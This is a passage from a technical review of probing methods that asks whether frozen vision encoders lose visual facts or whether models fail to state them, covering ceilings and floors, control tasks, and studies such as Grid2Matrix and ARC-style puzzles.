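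The result does not rule out a fault elsewhere in the model, which may have kept encoding the weights well but used them badly. The model's prediction error also rose twelvefold, and went from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an oracle that knows τ². Some of this increase was unavoidable because the model never sees τ², but Garg did not compute the lowest error attainable from the model's inputs.

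Headroom can vanish in two ways. Let h be the hidden variable that the model has to infer, here τ². If the target barely depends on h, the simple information already predicts it and the floor rises to meet the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity and bounds the headroom by

Δ ≤ E[L(O)² Var(h | O)] / Var(T),

where L(O) is the steepest rate at which T changes with h. If instead the input reveals little about h, the ceiling falls to the floor. For this weak identification the bound is

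Δ ≤ M² I(X; h | O) / (2 Var(T)),

where M is the largest change in T that h can cause, and the information is in natural units rather than bits. In the experiment the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by more than 0.35, so weak identification did most of the damage. With charts, the first problem would arise if captions usually repeated the printed number, and the second if the print were too blurred for anyone to read. Either way, scores on those charts would be almost no evidence about whether the model reads numbers.

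The floor can also differ greatly between real datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. The probe scored 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another. Predictions from sequencing depth alone scored 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 in both, so the model had recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom.

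### Four published probes, read again

Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent. Each floor came from a simple description of the input, such as the letter sequences in a place name, without using a language model. One claim concerns the board game Othello, where a move flips some of the opponent's discs, so the player who placed a disc may no longer own it. Garg computed the Othello floor from who placed each disc, ignoring flips.

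| Probe target | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello square as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello square as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
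| Truth of translations, trained on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

Scores for coordinates are R² and the rest are accuracies. The ranges for places cover Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The claim that these models represent geography holds up for the world and the United States, but not for New York City. Place names in the city often contain a borough or a street number, so spelling alone predicts location about as well as the better probe does. For Othello, the result depends on how the discs are labeled. A linear probe for black and white discs does worse than a record of who placed each disc. When the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe recovers nearly all the information that flips add to that record.

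On statements comparing two numbers, wording alone predicts truth with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on them proves little. The probe's transfer to Spanish–English translations is much better evidence, because the wording that predicts truth in the number comparisons doesn't predict it there.

Normalization is unreliable for the user-attribute probes because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. A difference of a point or two between probe and floor changes the normalized score greatly, so Garg compares the raw numbers instead. The conversations came from language models playing users with assigned attributes, and the attributes show in what those users write. These accuracies therefore cannot establish that the model forms a picture of its user, though it may well do so.

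In Garg's analysis, a place's name contains all the information that the model receives about the place, so strictly the floor and the ceiling are the same. The floor makes sense only as a measure of usable information, meaning what a decoder can learn from letter sequences and the probe's own training data. Garg could estimate the ceiling only in Othello, where the moves determine the board, because locating a city from its name takes knowledge that the training data do not supply. Setting the ceiling to 1 lowers any positive normalized score, while a weak floor raises it, so the shares in the table are approximate.

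### Adding the frozen layer

Garg's ceiling covers everything that the system receives. With a frozen layer in the middle, a low normalized score could come from that layer or from the parts after it. A second ceiling, for the best score attainable from the frozen layer's output, separates them. The true values must satisfy

perfect score ≥ input ceiling ≥ frozen-layer ceiling ≥ expected score,

because any prediction made from the frozen output is also a prediction made from the input. If the system has other inputs, such as the question, both ceilings have to include them.

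Suppose a classification task has an input ceiling of 95%, a frozen-layer ceiling of 80% and an observed accuracy of 66%.

| Gap | Points | Loss that it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score to input ceiling | 5 | Facts that the input does not settle |
| Input ceiling to frozen-layer ceiling | 15 | Information that the frozen layer discards |
| Frozen-layer ceiling to observed score | 14 | Information that later parts do not use or report, or that the scoring tool misses |

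With a floor of 10%, the system recovers 56 points, which is 80% of the 70 points available after the frozen layer and 66% of the 85 available in the input. The 80% figure is the fair one for judging the trained parts, but the 66% figure is the one to use when deciding whether to rely on the system.

The last gap includes facts that the model ignored, so it does not measure unfaithfulness alone. When the report has a fixed vocabulary, evaluators can split this gap at another ceiling, which is the best score that someone who knew everything in the frozen output could earn using only that vocabulary. They can also remove the frozen loss by replacing perception with correct descriptions and checking what errors remain.

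When a metric averages over several facts, its ceiling is the average of the ceilings for the individual facts. The ceiling of 7 out of 10 in the opening example is correct only if the three lost facts can never be guessed. If each were a yes-or-no question with even odds, guessing would get half of them right on average, and the ceiling would be 8.5.

### Which way the estimates err

For a continuous encoder, the frozen-layer ceiling comes from training probes on the encoder's output and taking the best result on held-out data. Pimentel and colleagues show that the result is a lower bound:

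I(T; Z) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average log loss).

The shortfall is the distance between the probe's predicted probabilities and the true ones. A successful probe therefore gives a lower bound on how much information can be recovered. A probe may fail even when the information is present, because it has the wrong form or too few examples. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

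Underestimating the ceiling inflates the model's normalized score. If the evaluator in the example above had estimated the frozen-layer ceiling at 70% instead of 80%, the system would seem to recover 56 of 60 points, or 93%. In Garg's meta-analysis, using linear decoders throughout gave an estimated ceiling of 0.63 and a normalized score of 0.95. Using the exact ceiling of 0.82 and a wider choice of probes gave a normalized score of 0.78. The model had missed about a fifth of the headroom, but in the linear analysis it seemed to have missed only a twentieth. For oversight, underestimating the ceiling is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it attributes the model's omissions to the frozen component. Underestimating the floor also inflates the normalized score.

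Garg estimated the ceiling using ridge regression, a small neural network and two versions of gradient-boosted trees as decoders. Garg trained the decoders on one part of the data, chose among them on a second, and computed the final score on a third. Choosing and scoring on the same data would inflate the estimate, because a decoder can be chosen partly for a lucky score. In two artificial settings with known answers, the estimates came close to the exact values. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for typical families of predictors, the error in estimated usable information shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and that richer families need more examples.

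The highest attainable score lies somewhere between the best probe's score and the input ceiling, and evaluators can report that whole range. With a best probe at 70% and an input ceiling of 95%, the system in the example recovers between 66% and 93% of the headroom. That interval is wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only the upper figure.

### What neuroscience learned about ceilings

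Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem. They score models by how well the models' activations predict recorded brain activity, usually as a correlation. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model cannot reach 1, and the highest attainable score is called the noise ceiling. If a signal has variance s², the noise has variance v, and the researchers average n repetitions of the same stimulus, the ceiling is

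√(s² / (s² + v/n)).

Researchers estimate the highest attainable score from how well repeated trials agree, because the true signal is unknown. When signal and noise variance are equal, the highest attainable score is 0.71 for a single trial and 0.89 for an average of four.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for four common estimators and checks them on simulated and real recordings. Two of the estimators apply to averaged trials. Across-trial variance estimates the noise from the scatter between trials and subtracts it. Split-half reliability correlates the averages of two halves of the trials and corrects for the smaller samples. The other two apply to single trials. Leave-one-out correlation compares each trial with the average of the others, while trial-to-mean correlation includes the trial itself in the average.

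When the brain responds in the same way on every trial, all four methods work reasonably well. Across-trial variance is accurate for long recordings, and so is split-half reliability if the noise level is constant. As the number of trials grows, leave-one-out correlation approaches the true ceiling from below, and trial-to-mean correlation usually approaches it from above.

When the response itself varies, as it does between people, the first two methods underestimate the ceiling by an amount proportional to 1/n. As the number of trials grows, the two single-trial methods converge to a value that is too low, so trial-to-mean correlation can no longer serve as an upper bound. A fifth method, which has no such formula, trains a linear model to predict one trial from the others and extrapolates to an unlimited number of trials. Its estimates also tend to be too low, which Maier and colleagues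 think may explain why published models often score above their supposed ceiling.

Estimates can also be too high. In short recordings with weak signals, this can happen with the two methods for averaged trials, because they replace negative estimates with zero but keep the overestimates. Noise shared between trials inflates the estimate from every method, because the methods count it as signal.

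When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the raw score divided by that bound, with the upper end capped at 1.

These estimators do not work for frozen components. As Garg points out, a noise ceiling reflects how much a response varies from trial to trial, whereas a ceiling on information reflects how much the input reveals about the target. A frozen encoder normally gives the same output for the same image every time, so the estimated noise ceiling would be 1 even if the encoder had discarded every number printed in the image.

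### Probes that learn the task themselves

An old objection to using the strongest probe is that a powerful probe with enough training data might learn the task on its own. Its success would then be no evidence that the layer had contributed anything.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They used a task in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the matching control task, every distinct word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They define

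selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network scored almost the same on the real task (97.2% and 97.3%). On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's result gives much less reason to think that the layer represents grammar. The linear probe was also slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

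Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning a task from a representation and extracting the answer from it, arguing that the two are the same in information terms. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) instead questions the assumption that random labels keep a representation from helping with the control task, since the representation still identifies the word, which is half of that task. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

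These positions conflict less once we separate two uses of a probe. The first is to estimate the ceiling, by testing whether anything trained on the frozen output could recover the fact. If a probe recovers it on held-out data, then recovery is possible, even if the probe did most of the computation, so the strongest probe is the right choice. The second is to show that the layer itself has computed grammar, truth or a board position. This is a stronger claim, and it needs a control task or a floor. Low selectivity does not refute the claim, but it leaves us unable to tell whether the probe relied on spurious features, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

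Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will recover an answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, was about 0.28 in the Llama model tested and 0.26 in the Qwen model.

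Conditional probing deals with a different mistake. Researchers often score a representation and a simple baseline separately and subtract one from the other. But suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love", and drops it for words whose identity settles the matter. Most words are unambiguous, so the layer scores below a plain list of words and seems to know nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both sources at once:

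gain = score(baseline + representation) − score(baseline alone).

Conditional probing measures what a representation adds to the baseline, without penalizing it for omitting what the baseline already supplies. In ELMo, simply subtracting the baseline's score gave the first and second contextual layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about part of speech, while conditional probing gave them 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the two layers therefore came from losing information that the words themselves already carried.

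The gain still has to be compared with the headroom, the largest gain attainable. In Garg's meta-analysis, the gain from conditional probing with linear decoders fell from 0.58 on the original data to 0.31 on the shifted data, which on its own would suggest that the representation had become about half as good. But the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain was 0.95 of the headroom on both datasets.

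For vision-language models, the natural baseline is a probe trained only on the question, and its score is the floor. A second probe, trained on the question and the encoder's output together, estimates the frozen-layer ceiling. The difference between the two scores is the estimated headroom. Probing the encoder's output alone would count information as lost even when the question already supplies it.

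## Does a frozen vision encoder lose the facts, or does the model fail to state them?

Sometimes the encoder loses the facts, and sometimes it keeps them but the model fails to state them. Which happens more depends largely on the size of the detail. When the relevant details are large in the image, a small probe can often read them from the encoder's output even when the full model gets them wrong. When details are smaller than the encoder's patches, or when two images look nearly alike, the probes start to fail too.

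### From pixels to words

*Grid2Matrix*, mentioned earlier for its grid transcription test, traces the path of an image through two open vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen's encoder divides a 512×512 image into 1,024 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers. A merger then combines every 2×2 block of neighboring vectors into one, so the language model receives 256 vectors. InternVL first shrinks the image to 448×448 pixels and uses 14×14 patches, so it also starts with 1,024 vectors and reduces their number before passing them to the language model.

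Detail can disappear at any of these stages. InternVL's resizing removes almost a quarter of the pixels. Qwen's encoder has room to keep everything in a patch, since 16×16 pixels in three color channels make 768 values and its vector has 1,152, but its training may not reward keeping it all. The merger can blur neighboring patches together. The language model can then attend to the wrong vector, or lose its place while writing a long answer.

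A probe on the encoder's output, before the merger, separates the resizing and the encoder from everything that follows.

### Copying out a colored grid

In the Grid2Matrix task, the model sees a square grid of colored cells and a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write the matching table of numbers. The image size is fixed, so grids with more cells have smaller cells. The researchers asked for only the numbers, without written reasoning, and measured the share of correct cells. With three colors, guessing gets about 33%.

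For the probe, they froze each open model's encoder and trained a small classifier on 8,000 labelled grids. The classifier predicts each cell's color from the encoder's output at that position in the image. They tested it on 10,000 new grids. The table gives the percentage of cells correct for grids with three colors.

| Grid | InternVL3.5-8B, written | Qwen3-VL-8B, written | GPT-5.2, written | Gemini 3 Pro, written | InternVL3.5-8B, probe | Qwen3-VL-8B, probe |
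|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 98.1 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 9×9 | 64.8 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 12×12 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 20×20 | – | – | 64.4 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 32×32 | – | – | 34.1 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 48×48 | – | – | – | – | 98.8 | 72.3 |
| 64×64 | – | – | – | – | 69.3 | 54.8 |

Qwen's written answers fell to 34.98% on 12×12 grids, barely better than guessing, while its probe scored almost perfectly on 32×32 grids. The open models have no grid size with both kinds of score. A probe on 12×12 grids would very likely also score close to 100%, because each cell there covers the area of about seven patches. If so, the encoder allows nearly perfect accuracy at 12×12, and Qwen's written answers achieve almost none of the possible improvement over guessing.

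Comparisons of written accuracy on 12×12 grids alone support the same conclusion. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has the same type of encoder as the 8B model but a larger language model, wrote 62.37% of the cells correctly. A better encoder didn't produce a similar gain in InternVL. The 38B model's encoder has 6 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the 14B model's. The larger encoder had better probe scores on 64×64 grids (73.34% against 69.27%), but the 38B model's written accuracy on 12×12 grids was lower (39.56% against 46.15%).

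The pattern of mistakes also fits a failure after the encoder. The open models' written answers generally get worse from left to right and from top to bottom, the order they write in, with a partial recovery in the last rows. Going from three colors to ten cut Qwen's probe score on 48×48 grids from 72.31% to 54.40%, but raised its written accuracy on 6×6 grids from 69.59% to 82.22%. The researchers suggest that a varied grid gives the model more landmarks for keeping its place. White was the easiest color for the probes, but the written answers did badly on it once the grids became difficult.

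Some scores partly reflect the scoring method. GPT-5-mini got 0.0% of cells right on 32×32 grids, well below the guessing rate. Any answer the scoring program cannot parse counts as zero, so this result probably reflects the answers' format more than the model's perception. The test protocol also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some short, since a 32×32 table has 1,024 numbers plus separators.

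The exact-match scores, which count only grids with no errors, should also be read with caution. On 4×4 grids, the researchers report 0% exact matches for Qwen and 96.6% of cells correct. If every grid had at least one error among its 16 cells, cell accuracy could not exceed 93.75%, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers.

### Is the comparison fair?

The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled grids, while the model received one instruction and no examples. The researchers also gave the probe the part of the encoder's output that belongs to each cell. The model had to locate every cell itself and keep count through an answer of several hundred symbols.

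These advantages matter for any claim about the language model, but not for estimating the encoder's ceiling (see the previous section). The gap between 35% and 100% comes from a lack of practice, the difficulty of writing long tables and possibly an inability to use the vectors at all, so it isn't evidence that the model knew the colors and failed to report them.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are closed models, so outsiders cannot probe their encoders to measure how much information the encoders retain. The models' errors on 20×20 grids could occur because the encoder loses the facts or because the model fails to state them.

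### Where the encoder runs out of detail

The probes begin to miss cells once a patch contains more than one. On 48×48 grids, there are 2.25 cells per patch, and the probe on Qwen's encoder read 72.31% of the cells, while the probe on InternVL's read 98.75%. Both encoders produce 1,024 vectors at this stage, and InternVL's are slightly shorter, so the number and length of the vectors don't explain the difference.

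Each encoder has blind spots, regions of the image where the probe recovers facts less accurately. These regions stay in the same places when the grid size or the number of colors changes.

Accuracy also depends on how the cells line up with the patches. It peaks at 32×32, where each patch holds exactly one cell, and again at 48×48, where each 2×2 block of patches holds 3×3 cells. Cells well inside a patch are the easiest to read, and cells split by a boundary are the hardest. On 64×64 grids every cell touches a boundary, and the probes do worse than on some less neatly aligned grids, such as 65×65. An evaluator can test for this effect by moving a chart a few pixels and repeating the question. The facts on the chart stay the same, so any systematic change in the answers comes from how the system processes the image.

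The lowest probe scores probably understate what the encoders preserve. To read a 64×64 grid, the probe stretches the 32×32 array of vectors by blending neighbors, then applies the same classifier everywhere. Four cells therefore draw mainly on one vector, and only the blending helps the classifier tell them apart. A classifier with access to all four colors but not the cell's position could get 59% right by always choosing the most common of the four. Qwen's 54.81% is below that, so the encoder may have lost the colors, or the probe may have failed to match them to the right cells. The blind spots are ambiguous in the same way, because the encoder may store color differently there. However, InternVL's 98.75% on 48×48 grids shows that this probe can work with more than one cell per patch.

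Grid2Matrix also gives an idea of how much detail an encoder misses when it is kept frozen. Qwen3-VL's developers started from a pretrained encoder, SigLIP2, and trained it further along with the rest of the model. On 32×32 grids, a probe read 75.39% of the cells from the original encoder and 100% from the trained one. For InternVL3.5-8B on 48×48 grids, the same kind of training raised the probe's score from 70.89% to 98.75%. Qwen's developers also changed how the encoder represents position, so training alone may not account for all of Qwen's gain. Many of the original blind spots remained after training.

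### Storms that look alike

A grid can be too fine for an encoder to resolve. An encoder can also fail on natural images when large differences in the world produce only small differences in appearance.

In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) tested whether frozen image encoders preserve information about the strength of tropical cyclones. Using infrared satellite images, they trained probes to predict the air pressure at the storm's center, which is lower in stronger storms. They divided the average error by the overall spread in pressure, so always guessing the average pressure would score about 1.0. Errors rose for storms below 980 hectopascals, where most have a clear eye and start to look alike.

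A simple linear probe might have been too weak to find the information, so stronger probes were tried on DINOv3, the encoder that had done best. A small neural network had an error of 0.382 on moderate storms and 0.473 on intense ones. A transformer probe did better on moderate storms, at 0.284, but no better on intense ones, at 0.503. The encoder's outputs for intense storms also varied along about 60% fewer independent directions.

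The images contain more information than these probes recovered. A network that Yao and colleagues trained directly on the pixels had an error of about 0.4 on intense storms, so the input ceiling from the previous section is higher than the best score from the frozen layer. The encoder therefore most likely loses the information. However, the margin is small, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because the pixel network's error is relative to the spread in its own evaluation set.

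The result also does not settle whether frozen encoders in general lose the facts. The main probes read a single summary vector for each image, while a vision-language model usually receives the vectors of all the patches. Averaging the patch vectors gave the same decline on intense storms, but averaging also discards detail. The video encoder V-JEPA2 reached 0.334 on intense storms, but it saw short clips, so it may have gained from the extra frames rather than from preserving more of each one.

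### A fact that becomes readable again

A probe can also wrongly suggest that an encoder has lost information. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes to predict an object's usual color, such as yellow for a banana, from a gray photograph. They used images of 708 kinds of object and tested each probe on kinds left out of its training. Probes on the encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 predicted the right color for 41.5% to 43.8% of the objects, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common color.

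Chen and colleagues then compared encoders before and after training as part of a vision-language model. After training, an object's usual color was harder for a linear probe to read from the encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, and the object's identity was much harder to read. Little changed in the third model, PaliGemma. But when they probed Molmo and mPLUG-Owl further along, inside the language model, both facts were largely readable again. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery in object identity happened in the component that connects the encoder to the language model.

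That component receives the image only through the encoder. By the data-processing inequality, the encoder's output must have contained the information about the object, in a form that a linear probe could not use. An evaluator who had probed only the encoder would have underestimated how much information could be recovered from its output.

The recovery of color is weaker evidence that color itself passed through the encoder. A language model that recognizes a banana can supply "yellow" from what it learned about bananas, so the encoder may have passed on only the object's identity. When Chen and colleagues ran the models on blank images, the probes did only about as well as always giving the most common answer, so the recovered signal did depend on the picture.

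They also asked the models directly for the usual color of each object. Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best probe of its language model (42.7%). PaliGemma was right only 4.1% of the time, compared with 43.2% for its probe. The gap between what a probe recovers and what the model states can thus range from none to nearly everything the probe recovers, even for the same question about the same photographs. When they asked what color the object was in the image, the correct answer was always gray, but the three models gave it for only 15% to 23% of the objects.

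### What a probe reads and what a model states

Text-only models show similar gaps, which a vision encoder cannot explain. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled requests to an AI agent on three points: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, such as making a booking. Their probes read the model's internal state just before it started to answer. They also gave the model the label definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to state the three labels.

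For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of 920 requests, and the model's statements did so for 68.0%. Only the probes got all three right for 29.6% of requests, and only the statements did for 3.6%.

Much of the probes' success doesn't depend on the language model. A classifier that used only patterns of words and letters got all three labels right 86.0% of the time. The probes recovered about 57% of the headroom above that baseline, and the model's statements were 18 points below it. The classifier learned the labelling scheme from the same 1,600 examples as the probes, and it has no hidden knowledge that it fails to express. The scheme includes conventions that need learning, such as counting "Find a hotel" as only looking, even if the user will probably want to book.

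The probes found something beyond word patterns. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, against at most 38.6% for the text-only classifiers. Choo and colleagues caution that a trained probe and a fixed prompt are different kinds of access, and that other prompts or further training might elicit the labels. The gap was 18.5 points for whether a request needs outside information, but only 1.2 points for whether it changes something.

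In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a larger gap with engineering sketches written out as text. Each sketch lists shapes and their coordinates, and the task is to choose the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Scores are macro-F1, which weights each relation equally and ranges from 0 to 1, with random guessing at about 0.125. Across eight models, probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' own choices scored 0.028 to 0.344.

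Part of this gap comes from the models' bias toward certain labels. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Liang and colleagues corrected for this by measuring each model's bias toward each label when the prompt contained no sketch. After this calibration, the models scored 0.142 to 0.380, so most of the gap remained.

The probes' scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Liang and colleagues probed untrained networks of the same design, with random weights, and got scores of 0.475 to 0.546. An untrained network can still rearrange its input in ways that help a probe. Only the remaining 0.17 to 0.22 of the trained models' scores reflects what they gained from training.

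### Fine-tuning as a test

Giving the model the same training as the probe can make the comparison fairer. Liang and colleagues did this with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Every method in the table except the plain prompt learned from 400 examples.

| Macro-F1 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without training | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
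| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.680 | 0.699 |
| Probe on the frozen model | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| Decision trees on the sketch's numbers | 0.484 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

With equal training, the gap disappeared, and the models' statements were slightly better than the probes. LoRA can change a model's internal representations as well as how it reports them, so Liang and colleagues do not infer from this result that the models already represented the relations before fine-tuning. The models may have learned to compute them for the first time. Decision trees with a much larger training set reached about 0.70 without any language model, which shows that the numbers in the sketch contain enough information to compute the relations.

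The same test is more conclusive for a frozen vision encoder. If engineers train only the parts after the encoder and the system then states new facts correctly, those facts must have been in the encoder's output, unless the system could infer them from the question or from some regularity in the data. The fine-tuned language model is in effect a very large probe. The retrained-projector experiment in the opening section worked this way and showed that the frozen encoder had not lost the facts.

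In a similar case, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, paired pictures with edited copies that changed a familiar count, such as an ostrich given a third leg. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on edited pictures raised its accuracy on the cases they analyzed from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then copied layers of the fine-tuned language model into the original model, a group at a time, and accuracy rose to the same 65.2%. The improvement therefore came from how the language model used the image and needed no change to the encoder.

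Such a gain can still be misleading, because if most of the edits add one leg or stripe, a model could improve by answering one more than the usual number. Testing the fine-tuned model on the unedited pictures as well would expose that shortcut.

As with a probe, a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the training may have been too short or used too few examples.

### Decodable facts that the model does not use

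A language model's answer may not depend on a fact even when that fact is present inside the model. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, and the later layers compute the answer from the first alone. A probe can read the second number perfectly even though changing that number never changes the answer.

The ostrich pictures come close to this. Zhou and colleagues showed 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal pictures it got right, it gave the same answer to the edited version. They also trained probes to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. When the model answered with the familiar count, the probes could clearly read the true count at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In later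 layers the familiar count became dominant.

To test whether the readable count had any influence, they ran the 3B model on the normal picture and, at a single layer, replaced its internal state at the last position of the prompt with the state from the edited picture. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference from the familiar count towards the true one. Replacing the state after the last layer transfers the whole effect of the edit, which was 0.301 on the model's internal scale. Replacing it just before layer 27 produced a shift of 0.067 (22% of the whole effect), and replacing it just after that layer produced 0.223 (74%). Replacements in the early layers did almost nothing.

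So the state at that position had little influence in the middle layers, even where a probe could read the true count from it. The middle layers may still contribute, because almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from attention, the step in which a model brings in information from other positions. The count may reach the answer from those positions, such as the ones that hold the image, while the copy the probe found plays little part.

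Liang and colleagues tried to change their models' answers from one relation to another by adding the average difference between the internal states for the two relations. At the strongest setting, this produced the intended answer in at most 7.0% of cases, about as often as random changes of the same size (up to 8.2%). This failure is only weak evidence that the models don't use the fact, because the added difference may have had the wrong direction. Successful interventions, like the replacement in the late layers of Qwen, show that the internal state does affect the answer.

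By the two-part criterion introduced earlier, an explanation isn't unfaithful for omitting a third leg that the model didn't use, but it would be misleading if it claimed that the model counted two legs.

Zhou and colleagues also devised a test that works on closed models because it needs no access to a model's internals. They blurred each image in seven steps and counted the answers that stayed the same at every step. For a yes-or-no question, random guessing would match the original answer all seven times only once in 128 tries. On RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture, about half of the answers never changed, although the strongest blur left no recognizable outlines. More than 90% of those unchanged answers were correct. Some may have been justified, since a blurred beach still looks like a place for an umbrella and not for a refrigerator. But a model can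 answer correctly this way without reading any fine detail, so a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of what its encoder preserves.

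## What remains unfaithful once perception is correct?

Probes estimate how much visual information a model could have used. To judge the reasoning, an evaluator can instead remove perception from the score. One way is to give the model a correct description of the image. Another is to let the model view the image itself and count only the facts it perceived correctly. In the worked example at the start, where the model correctly stated 5 of 10 facts, the first method would give it all 10 as text, and the second would measure how many of the 5 it went on to use.

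Some mistakes will remain after either correction, and not all of them are unfaithful. If a model reads two numbers correctly, adds them wrongly and shows the faulty sum, its explanation is still faithful because it shows the mistake.

### Giving the model a description

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) supplied descriptions for puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues suspected that models score low on these puzzles because of poor perception. A common view is that the low scores reflect weak reasoning, since people find the puzzles easy.

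In the one-stage setup, a model sees all the images and answers. In the two-stage setup, a model first describes each image separately, prompted to note things like objects, colors and shapes. The solving model then receives both the images and the descriptions. The describing model never sees two images at once, so it cannot include the rule in a description.

The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the task is to work out which drawings share a hidden concept, and in ACRE, it is to work out which objects switch on a board.

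| Puzzles | Solving model | Descriptions from | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | – | 8.05 |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | – | 62.0 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | – | 22.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 82.5 |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | – | 93.0 |

A model that improves with its own descriptions still uses the same encoder. So, as with the retrained projector, the encoder did not limit the Mini-ARC score to 8.05%, provided it received the same pixels in both setups.

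Wang and colleagues claim too much in attributing these gains entirely to better perception. They argue that the descriptions do not make the rule easier to infer, but a prompt that names the features worth noticing narrows the range of rules to consider. Descriptions also give the model more text and more computation to work with. Testing equally long descriptions that left out the relevant features would have shown how much of the gain came from content rather than length.

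GPT-4o's descriptions closed 85% of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o on ACRE (60.5 of 71 points). This is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 perceived these scenes poorly, but it doesn't show which part of LLaVA-1.5 caused the problem. Its encoder may have failed to represent the objects, or its language model may have failed to name them.

### Which errors were left

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and labeled each failure by the earliest step that went wrong. The last column below gives the success rate among puzzles without a perception error, calculated from their counts.

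| Puzzles and descriptions | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct | Correct if perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, none | 39 | 5 | 6 | 55% |
| Mini-ARC, own | 24 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Bongard-LOGO, none | 32 | 6 | 62 | 91% |
| Bongard-LOGO, own | 13 | 14 | 73 | 84% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5), none | 32 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5), own | 25 | 7 | 18 | 72% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5), from GPT-4o | 0 | 9 | 41 | 82% |

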